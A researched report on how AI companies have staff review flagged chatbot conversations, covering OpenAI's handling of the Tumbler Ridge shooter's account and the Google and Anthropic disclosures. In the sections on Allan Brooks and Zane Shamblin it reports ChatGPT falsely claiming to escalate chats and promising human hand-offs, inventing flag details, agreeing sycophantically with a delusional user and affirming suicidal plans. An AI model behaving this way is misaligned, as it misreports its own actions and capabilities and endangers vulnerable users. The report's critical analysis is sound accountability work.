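Trusted Contact includes an in-chat notice, but OpenAI describes no similar notice for people who write about violence. Jesse Van Rootselaar wrote about violence in ChatGPT, and OpenAI reviewed and banned her account in June 2025. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

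Companies normally keep the details of a safety review private. The shooting made this one public, through press reports, a letter from OpenAI to the Canadian government, and 41 lawsuits. These sources all agree that software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI didn't call the police. They differ on who decided not to call, and why.

### The review in June 2025

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the review, shortly after the shooting. The user had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI confirmed the ban and, according to the news report *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, acknowledged that it had considered alerting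 the authorities.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 February 2026, in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then examined it. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

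The victims' lawsuits give a different account of the decision about whether to alert the police. Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that complaints filed on 2 September 2026 allege OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. The complaints allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and political contacts under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

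| | OpenAI's statements | Press reports | Plaintiffs' filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the account came up | Software detected a breach of the usage policy | Software flagged scenarios involving gun violence | Software flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Staff involved | No number given | About a dozen in the discussion | Two who reviewed the account |
| Their assessment | No credible and imminent planning | Some urged the company to tell the police | A credible threat to real people |
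| Who decided against a referral | Not named, but not Lehane | Company leaders, or the staff themselves | Lehane or someone under him, with Sam Altman's approval |

The figure of two reviewers comes from McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). It is compatible with the Journal's dozen, because two people could have reviewed the account and ten more could have joined the debate about it. The plaintiffs also told the court that nearly everyone involved in the review worked in California. They had a reason to stress this, since they want the case heard there, but it suggests that OpenAI's own staff made the decision, regardless of who first reads flagged chats.

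The allegation about Lehane has the least support. One complaint makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but can't yet document. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and said that the investigators report to Kwon. Kwon also denied that public relations played any role but, in the remarks that NPR quoted, didn't deny that investigators had recommended a referral. Press accounts also differ on who decided not to call the police. Mother Jones (2026) wrote that company leaders made the decision after staff had debated it, while Fortune (2026) wrote that the staff themselves made it.

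OpenAI has worded its criterion in two ways. O'Leary's letter refers to planning that is credible *and* imminent, while an earlier company statement, reported by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, referred to a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Someone who writes in June about a credible plan to attack a school the following winter would meet the "or" version but not the "and" version. OpenAI's blog post of August 2025 also limited police reports to imminent threats, so reviewers probably applied something close to the stricter version. If so, some of them could have thought the user dangerous even though OpenAI followed its own rule in not referring her. That would reconcile much of OpenAI's account with the plaintiffs'.

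### What the user learned from the ban

Neither O'Leary's letter nor the press coverage quotes the ban notice, so it isn't publicly known whether the notice mentioned that a person had read the chats. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI writes that most enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line", which a notice can do without mentioning human review.

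She may have guessed that a person was involved in banning her, but a ban looks the same to the user whether a person or a program decided on it. OpenAI explains in an EU report that staff typically identify the violations behind bans, but few banned users will have read it. She was even less likely to learn that employees had discussed reporting her to the police.

After the ban she used a second account. Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who reviewed large parts of her chat history, reported in September 2026 that she told ChatGPT what had happened to the first account and that the chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarised his reporting. ChatGPT presumably had no access to the reviewers' notes, so its explanation would have been a guess, but it is the only explanation of the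 flag that she is publicly known to have received. According to Follman, she kept discussing violence with the chatbot until the day of the attack.

OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the RCMP announced her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Follman asked OpenAI whether its software had ever flagged that account and got no answer. This is probably the most important gap in the public story. Either the software failed for months to flag the account, or it did flag it, in which case somebody may have read her chats again or the flag may have waited in a queue.

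One of the April lawsuits argues that the ban was only a one-off deactivation that was easy to get around, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). The suit, brought on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with catastrophic injuries, cites OpenAI's own customer service guidance as evidence.

### How OpenAI changed its criteria

O'Leary wrote that under OpenAI's revised rules, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. The revised criteria, which the April post also describes, are flexible and don't require a stated target, means and timing. The claim about the June account was easy to make once everyone knew what its owner had done. OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at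 which its software flags violence. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, which was before the shooting, but didn't mention any effort to review accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rules. Such a review might have brought up this account before the shooting.

Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

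### The lawsuits and the chat logs

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. The government of British Columbia sued later that month. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

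The main question in the suits is whether a company whose staff have read a threat must pass it on. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted as something like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. On 18 November, OpenAI's lawyers moved to dismiss all the cases, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. They also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, McIntyre reported.

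The therapist comparison is stronger after the human review than before it. A therapist's duty depends on what the therapist knows or should know about a patient, and until somebody read the chats, OpenAI had only a classifier's score. Once staff had read them and, if the plaintiffs are right, judged the threat credible, OpenAI knew roughly what a therapist would have known.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley found that OpenAI had given no compelling reason to override the public's usual access to court records, and that a blanket request made little sense when the press had already published many of the conversations. Corley ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the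 chats about weapons and explosives. The parties have 14 days to propose how to file those chats under seal.

OpenAI had invoked British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation, but Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT. That leaves open whether the law can cover a chatbot, and another company might argue the point better. But for now, users can't assume that their chats have the protection this law gives to email.

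A conversation that its author probably thought was private has thus gone from a classifier to a dozen employees and then to the police, and it will soon be public. Few people will give much weight to a mass murderer's privacy, but courts can order the release of other people's chats too, and a company that stores conversations for safety review has more to hand over.

### The privacy commissioner's investigation

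British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also trying to get documents from OpenAI. In February 2026, the office first asked for the company's policies and practices and for details of the shooter's interactions with its products. OpenAI didn't comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order. The commissioner's office announced the challenge on 27 October, according to OIPC's *Newsroom* page.

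The investigation may not reveal much about the reviewers. The office is mainly examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, and whether that use was appropriate given that the answers might influence someone's actions. Whether OpenAI told users that staff might read their chats is a separate question, though the policies and practices the office has requested could well be relevant.

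### More review and more disclosure

Most of those who commented on the case in Tumbler Ridge, in the Canadian government and in the lawsuits want OpenAI to catch more threats and tell the police about them sooner. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

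In June 2025, software flagged the right account, people read it, and some of them reportedly saw the danger. Having staff read more conversations therefore wouldn't have changed the decision not to call the police. A lower bar for calling the police would have changed it, and closer attention to banned users might have turned up the second account. Nobody can know whether a police visit that summer would have prevented the attack the following February. Because this kind of danger is so rare, most of the extra people reported under a lower bar would be harmless.

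The other lesson is that companies should be more open about having people read users' conversations. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* described the problem as balancing public safety against surveillance of individuals by companies and governments. Michael Harvey, British Columbia's privacy commissioner, made a broader complaint in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (Harvey, 2026), two days after the commissioner's office announced OpenAI's court challenge. Harvey compared giving consent online to sitting in an airliner's cockpit with a thick manual and a control stick that may not be connected to anything. ChatGPT users who accept terms that don't mention human readers are in a similar position.

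The two lessons conflict at one point, because a notice sent while staff are deciding whether to call the police could tip off an attacker. In this case, OpenAI alerted the user anyway by banning her, while the police, who might have acted, heard nothing for eight months. Mentioning human readers in the ban notice would have added little that she could use. It might have worried her enough to make her stop, though that is speculation.

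If OpenAI calls the police, it has a good reason to wait until they have acted before telling the user. That reason doesn't apply when a reviewer dismisses the flag. A general notice at sign-up doesn't tip off any particular user, because everyone sees the same words. Reviewers could still lose some evidence if the notice led people with violent plans to discuss them elsewhere, but anyone who has followed the news coverage of Tumbler Ridge already knows that OpenAI's staff read flagged chats.

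If OpenAI flags more conversations and refers them more readily, its staff will read the chats of more people who meant no harm, and those people have a stronger claim to be told.

OpenAI could also disclose more to the public without alerting any user. For the second half of 2025, it reported 75 government requests for the content of users' data, and it granted 62 of them at least in part. It also reported ten emergency requests and granted one. These figures cover only government requests, so they would not include a case like the one in June 2025, when staff considered going to the police and the company decided against it.

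## Users told by ChatGPT that a human was reviewing when none was

OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, possibly without her ever knowing. In 2025, ChatGPT told other users that a person would review their conversation or take it over, though it had no known way to arrange either. It told Allan Brooks this at the end of a three-week delusion, and Zane Shamblin in the weeks before he died by suicide. Both cases are now in court, as is Adam Raine's, whose parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages and nobody intervened.

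### Allan Brooks asks ChatGPT to report itself

Brooks, a 47-year-old small-business owner in Canada, had no history of mental illness. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the technology the world relies on was in imminent danger. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that the conversation took 300 hours and exceeded a million words. Brooks stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

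Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and claimed that the chat was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. Brooks asked for proof. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that ChatGPT said phrases such as "I've been manipulated" automatically set off a critical flag, and that OpenAI's safety and moderation teams would review the session by hand.

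Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis in October 2025. Adler wrote that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether software has flagged a chat. Even so, after four years at the company, he found its claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

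Nolan concludes that nothing ChatGPT told Brooks about the reports was true. That goes slightly further than OpenAI's answer, which addressed what the chatbot can do. Software could still have flagged the chat without that information reaching ChatGPT. But a safety reviewer is unlikely to have read it, because OpenAI's investigators at one time didn't search for signs of psychological distress.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. The statement, as Fortune quoted it, didn't mention the false claims of human review.

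Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's customer support staff himself several times and described the psychological harm. Their replies became increasingly generic. In one, they treated his message as a question about settings and explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. According to Adler, support never passed the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

Adler then ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. More than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was unique. These classifiers score the chatbot's replies. Safety review mostly looks for danger in what users write, and a company that checks only for that will miss conversations in which the chatbot is the main problem.

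### Zane Shamblin and the promised hand-off

Shamblin, 23, had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in early June 2025. About a month later, ChatGPT replied to one of these messages with "i'm letting a human take over from here", and described this human as someone trained to support him. The CNN report *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, confirmed the exchange from the chat logs, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from the family's lawsuit.

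Shamblin asked whether ChatGPT could really do that. It said it couldn't and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". ChatGPT then encouraged him to keep talking to it instead of seeking help, according to the *Amended Complaint* (Marquez-Garrett, Bergman, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

Shamblin died on 25 July, after more than four hours of conversation in which ChatGPT mostly affirmed his plans. The *Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT promised him a human five more times in the last minutes, and that only one of those messages gave the number of a crisis line. No human joined the conversation.

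The false promise probably made things worse, though nobody can know whether a different message would have helped. ChatGPT told him to "hang tight" for someone who wasn't coming. It had also told him in July that it couldn't hand him over to a person, so he had little reason to believe the promise on the last night, even if it had been true.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support. In the statement CNN printed, the company didn't explain where the hand-off message came from.

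### Adam Raine and 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. ChatGPT isn't known to have promised him human review, but if his parents are right, his case shows that a conversation can be flagged without anyone reading it.

The teenager's parents allege that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline, Courthouse News reported. Fortune (2025) and Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen’s Suicide* both repeat the complaint's count of 377 flags. If that count is right, OpenAI had many chances to have a person review the conversations, including 23 at a 90 percent threshold.

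The figures may not come from OpenAI's internal records. The complaint attributes at least one score to the Moderation API, a tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers, so the plaintiffs could have run some of the messages through it afterwards. According to his parents, the API scored the last image Raine sent, on the day he died, at 0 percent for self-harm risk, which shows how badly such software can fail. A reviewer who saw only high-scoring items would not have seen the image, though one who had opened the chat because of an earlier flag might have.

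The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could "flag messages for human review" and stop dangerous conversations, but chose not to do so for self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents point out that the company uses such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. This comparison supports the argument for stopping conversations better than the argument for human review, because software can block a request for song lyrics or end a conversation about suicide at almost no cost, while reading every message flagged for self-harm would take thousands of people.

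In October 2025 the parents amended their claim. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amendment, alleges that OpenAI removed suicide-prevention safeguards twice before Raine's death, both times to increase engagement. If a court accepted this allegation, the accusation would change from recklessness to intentional misconduct.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' counts could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have recommended help more than 100 times even if software flagged 377 messages and no employee read them.

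### Where the lawsuits stand

The Shamblins sued in November 2025. Tech Justice Law, which is part of their legal team, says on its page *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that their claims include wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn, and that they are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Sam Altman of manslaughter. They also want the court to make OpenAI end conversations about suicide automatically and notify a user's emergency contact. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature now provides a version of this notification, but only for adults who have chosen to use it.

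Brooks sued in Los Angeles too, as San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows. The order of 3 February 2026 brought together his case, the Shamblins', the Raines' and others in San Francisco. It covered 12 lawsuits and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August. This early, organisational step didn't test any of the allegations.

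One of the first disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI describes it in filings as a "software based service" and not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict product liability, under which a plaintiff needn't prove carelessness, generally applies only to products. If OpenAI wins this dispute, the families would have to rely more on negligence, which depends on what a careful company would have done with the flags OpenAI had.

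### Why a chatbot makes such claims

A language model generates text that fits the conversation so far and the patterns it learned in training. It can act outside the chat only through *tools*, commands that the model writes and other software carries out, such as a web search. ChatGPT had no tool for sending a conversation to staff, so when it wrote that it was escalating Brooks's chat, it did not send the chat to anyone.

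The review system runs separately from the chat model, so even if a classifier had flagged Brooks's message, the model wouldn't have received the result unless OpenAI's engineers had chosen to pass it back.

The model's training data probably included thousands of exchanges in which a support agent or crisis counsellor truthfully wrote "I'm passing you to a colleague". That sentence fits a conversation with an upset person well. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the New York Times that the version Brooks used was also unusually inclined to agree with users. A man who demands a report will be more satisfied with "I've reported it" than with "I can't", and once the model had written that it had filed a report, a request for proof led it to invent matching details.

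Shamblin's case is less certain. His parents' lawyers describe the hand-off message as a broken pop-up, which would mean that OpenAI wrote it in advance, but the wording suggests otherwise. A prewritten message would normally be the same each time, whereas the July message used his first name and was mostly in lower case, like the rest of the chatbot's slang with him, and only one of the five versions on the last night included the crisis line. ChatGPT's explanation that the message appears automatically can't settle this, because the model had no more access to information about OpenAI's safeguards than he did.

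A chatbot without information about the review system can also give users false reassurance. In the BrightCanary test of parental alerts, ChatGPT told a supposed 13-year-old that nobody would read the chat and contact the parents. The table shows what the chatbot would have needed to make each of these statements reliably.

| What ChatGPT told the user | What it would have needed | What is known |
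|---|---|---|
| It was escalating Brooks's chat | A tool for sending chats to staff | OpenAI confirmed that it had none |
| Brooks's words had set off a flag | Access to the classifier's results | It had none, according to Adler |
| A human was taking over from it | A live link to a trained person | It later told Shamblin it couldn't do this |
| The hand-off message appears automatically | Knowledge of how OpenAI's safeguards work | Unconfirmed |
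| Nobody would read the teenager's chat | Knowledge of OpenAI's review and alerts | Contradicts OpenAI's description of parental alerts |

### Rules on honesty, and the lack of tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general rules that cover these statements. In its 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to mislead users and to be forthright about their own knowledge, capabilities and actions. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies, and to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know.

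ChatGPT's promises to Brooks broke OpenAI's rule against lying. But that rule doesn't fit this problem well, because a model can write a false sentence about human review without anything like an intention to deceive. The requirements to be open about capabilities and to admit ignorance are more useful. A model that followed them would have told Brooks that it had no way to report the chat.

It is hard to tell how often chatbots still get this wrong. The closest thing to a published check is the BrightCanary test, in which one person tried one product. Researchers could run a better test cheaply by asking each chatbot several hundred times whether a person can read the conversation, varying the user's age and distress, and comparing the answers with the company's help pages. Some of the test chats would have to be very long, like Brooks's, which was longer than most novels, because OpenAI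 has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in longer conversations.

### What an accurate answer would contain

Adler recommends that chatbots answer honestly about what they can do, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. If a user asks whether anyone will read the chat, ChatGPT could honestly answer, "Someone might. Software scans these chats, and OpenAI's staff may read the ones it flags. I can't see whether it has flagged this one, and I can't send it to anyone myself."

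The answer to Brooks should also have included the address of a team that handles such reports. When a user is in danger, the answer has to begin with the crisis line and make clear that nobody is on the way unless the user calls.

The model can't supply the facts for such an answer on its own, because OpenAI has changed its alerts several times since September 2025 and the model's training may end before the latest change. OpenAI would have to include a current description of the alerts in the instructions the model receives with each chat, and adapt it for accounts with a linked parent or a trusted contact.

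OpenAI could also give ChatGPT a working way to report a conversation. With one, it could have filed a real report when Brooks asked, though staff would have more chats to read. The confirmation should appear outside the chatbot's reply, perhaps as a banner with a reference number, because a model that can write "a human is taking over" can make up a convincing reference number too. The notice in Trusted Contact should also appear outside the reply, so that a user whom ChatGPT has falsely promised a human before can tell that people really will read the chat this time.

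## What Google and Anthropic tell users about human reviewers

Chatbots can't reliably tell users whether a person will read a conversation, so users depend on what the company publishes. Google, unlike OpenAI, mentions its reviewers in its privacy notice, but it is vague about when they read chats that a user has tried to keep private. Anthropic states that its staff can't read Claude conversations by default, but it describes the exceptions across several help articles that are not entirely consistent.

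### Google's warning

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated on 13 October 2026, lists eight purposes for which Google uses what people type, say or upload. The last is to "protect Google, our users and the public". Google says that human reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, look at some of the data for these purposes. It asks users not to enter "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

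Google's advice is unusually plain for a policy notice, but it is hard to put into practice because Gemini can search a user's email, files and photos and operate apps on an Android phone. If the *Keep activity* setting is on, reviewers may see a picture the user shared from Google Photos. They also review screenshots Gemini takes while operating an app, which can include anything visible on the screen.

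Google explains the reviewers' work in its Privacy Hub, a long set of questions and answers dated 26 October 2026. Much of the work is quality grading, in which reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. They also read chats to keep Gemini "safe and secure for everyone" and to deal with violations of Google's rules. Google describes both kinds of reading in one short answer, so a user could easily think they are the same activity and that one setting turns it off.

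Parts of the notice also reflect the 2019 dispute over Google Assistant. Google doesn't use audio from Gemini Live, the spoken version of Gemini, to improve its services unless the user agrees. The transcript doesn't have this protection because Google treats it like a typed chat. Gemini can also start by mistake when it detects something like "Hey Google", and Google uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce false activations. People's words may therefore be read after an accidental activation, even if nobody at Google hears the audio.

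### The exception for protection

Turning off Keep activity stops Google from using future chats to train its models or giving them to reviewers for that purpose. A temporary chat does the same for a single conversation. Neither stops Google from using chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

Google states this exception in the privacy notice, at the end of a long bullet point about managing activity, and again in the hub's answer on who has access to chats. But where the hub describes what happens when Keep activity is off, Google doesn't mention reviewers and says only that it saves chats for 72 hours so that Gemini can respond, process feedback and protect people. Google's example of protection in a temporary chat is keeping a copy in case of a system failure. A user who read only these passages would expect Google to keep a backup,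 but wouldn't expect a person to read the chat.

Google comes closest to defining safety review in a section on the legal grounds for using data under EU and UK law, where one of its examples is "reviewing suspicious activity and interactions that are flagged as problematic". OpenAI's plainest contract wording is also in a document for Europeans, though anyone can read both documents.

Google doesn't specify in that section what makes a chat "problematic". If a man turns off Keep activity and then writes about killing himself, Google could justify reading the chat as a way to protect a user. But he can't tell from the wording whether Google reads such chats or whether the exception is mainly for fraud and hacking.

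Reviewers can also see chats from users who have turned Keep activity off. If one of these users sends feedback about a bad answer, Google collects the user's previous 24 hours of chats along with it, including any about unrelated, sensitive subjects such as a medical symptom. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may keep it for three years.

The Gemini notice, which contains the warning about human reviewers, doesn't cover people who use Gemini without signing in. Google's general privacy policy applies to them instead.

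### Why users can't delete a reviewed chat

Google promises to disconnect chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, but it doesn't make that promise for chats its own employees see. A reviewer or a colleague has to be able to find an account to ban someone, and Google keeps temporary chats linked to the account for 72 hours. Users should probably assume that Google can identify them in a safety review.

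A disconnected chat can also keep details that help identify the user. Google may keep the user's language, device type and location with a reviewed chat, although it first replaces the exact location with an area that has at least 1,000 users. In an invented example, if an area has 1,000 users, one in 50 of them writes in Finnish, and one in ten of the Finnish writers has the same kind of tablet, only two people match those details, even without the text of the chat. Google doesn't state whether reviewers see such details.

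By default, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months, and users can delete them sooner. Neither kind of deletion removes chats that service providers have reviewed, which Google keeps for up to three years. Google says it doesn't delete these chats because they are no longer connected to an account. Disconnecting a chat hides the user's name from the contractor, but it also prevents the user from withdrawing the chat. Google could help by telling users which chats it has selected and giving them a few days to delete those chats before it disconnects them.

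Google doesn't exempt temporary chats from the three-year limit. Taken literally, its rules mean that a temporary chat is deleted after 72 hours if nobody reads it, but can be kept for up to three years if a safety reviewer does.

### Claude: no access by default

Anthropic has the opposite default. It writes in the help article *How does Anthropic protect the personal data of Claude users?* that its employees can't access conversations unless the user has agreed to share them as part of giving feedback, or a review is needed to enforce the company's rules. In the second case, "only designated members of our Trust & Safety team" may carry out the review, and only if they need to. This is probably the clearest description of safety review from any of the three companies, because it gives both the team and the reason.

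The first article's list of exceptions is incomplete, though, because it omits some people who can have access to chats. Since October 2025 Anthropic has trained its models on consumers' chats unless they decline. Before that, it did so only if users turned the setting on, as Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that if a user allows training, "a small number of personnel involved in model training" can have access to the chats after the company has removed the user ID.

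The second article's title includes the question "Who can view my conversations?", but the article doesn't answer it for flagged chats. It says Anthropic may still "use" them to improve its safety models, enforce its policies or advance its safety research, but doesn't mention the Trust & Safety staff who can read them. A third article, Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, covers only software that flags harmful content and filters that block replies.

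The privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 is more ambiguous. ConductAtlas compared it with the January version. In both, Anthropic reserves the right to use chats "flagged for safety review" to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. People or software could do this review. In the July version, Anthropic also says it may share data with outside service providers to investigate violations of its rules. These companies may only supply software, but if they supply reviewers, the "designated members" in the help article could include contractors.

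The July policy also explicitly allows Anthropic to share data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The January version already allowed disclosure to protect someone's health and safety, so the change mostly makes the policy clearer. But Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarised it for users as "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties", and few people would guess that this included the police.

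Anthropic can put a notice in front of every user, as it did when it changed its training rules in 2025. New users got the choice at sign-up, while existing users got a pop-up with a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude" and had to choose by a deadline to continue using Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). As MacRumors described it, the notice dealt with training and did not cover people reading flagged chats. Anthropic could have told existing users about that review by adding a sentence to the pop-up.

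### Two years for the chat, seven for the score

Anthropic normally removes a deleted chat from its servers within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If its software flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven.

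Google's three-year limit applies to chats that a person has reviewed, but Anthropic can keep a chat for two years once its software flags it, even if nobody ever opens it. Nothing in the article indicates that Anthropic deletes the chat sooner if a reviewer dismisses the flag. If a novelist's murder scene set off the classifier, Anthropic could keep the chat for two years even if the novelist deleted it the same day.

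Anthropic can keep a chat's score for five years or more after the chat is deleted. It doesn't explain what it does with these old scores. Using them to check how its classifiers perform would do users little harm. But if staff consulted them when a second chat on the same account was flagged, they would see that software had once rated the user as dangerous and would be unable to check the rating against the original chat.

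Anthropic was more open about identity in an older version of its *Privacy Policy*. It said it separated flagged material from the user ID before using it for training, but might "re-identify the materials" to enforce its rules. Claude's users therefore can't assume that the removal of their ID is permanent.

Anthropic doesn't use Claude's incognito chats to improve its models, even if the training setting is on. The articles on access and retention don't exempt incognito chats from flagging, so they are probably no more protected from safety review than temporary chats in ChatGPT or Gemini.

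### Does anyone read the chats that trigger a crisis banner?

Anthropic runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on Claude conversations. When it detects either, a banner directs the user to helplines from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. The classifier is also meant to react to fiction about suicide, which is acceptable because a novelist can dismiss an unnecessary banner with one click. Common Sense Media tested Claude and found that it offered crisis resources when users signalled self-harm, but still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

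It is less clear whether staff read these chats. In its published protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic describes the banner and Claude's supportive replies as the response to an automatic detection. It has separate internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a risk is, but mentions them only for cases it learns about in other ways, such as a report from another user. The most natural reading is that the classifier displays the banner without alerting anyone.

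Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits asking for methods of suicide or self-harm, and designated staff may read chats to enforce it. If a woman writes that she can't go on, she will probably see a banner, without anyone at Anthropic reading her chat. If she then asks Claude for a method, she violates the policy, so software may flag the chat and a person may read it. The reviewer would read her chat as a possible violation, although she may be the user in most danger. Anthropic's policy would allow the company to alert someone who could help her, but the protocol doesn't describe how or when it would.

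Claude is only for adults, and a classifier also flags a conversation for review if the user mentions being under 18. If a 16-year-old writes about self-harm and gives her age, a reviewer might therefore read the conversation because of her age, and she might then lose her account.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells people who see the banner that deciding to use the resources has no consequences for their account, but this promise doesn't cover what they have written. It also says "Your Claude activity stays private" and explains that Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines or to Koko, a nonprofit that provides a safety-planning tool. A frightened user could take "private" to mean that Anthropic's staff can't read the chat either.

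The banner already appears in the chat, so Anthropic could use it to tell users whether a person is reading the conversation. If nobody is, users need to know that too, so they don't wait for help.

### What users learn afterwards

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Five minutes of human review per ban would have required more than 900 full-time reviewers, so software must have made most of these decisions. Many of the bans may have had nothing to do with dangerous chats, because Anthropic also bans accounts created in countries it doesn't serve. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. That isn't the error rate for all bans, because people who think a ban is unfair are more likely to appeal.

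These figures from Anthropic, like OpenAI's, don't include the number of conversations staff read. Anthropic's help article on warnings and appeals explains how banned users can ask the safety team to investigate, but the company doesn't mention telling them whether a person read their chats before the ban.

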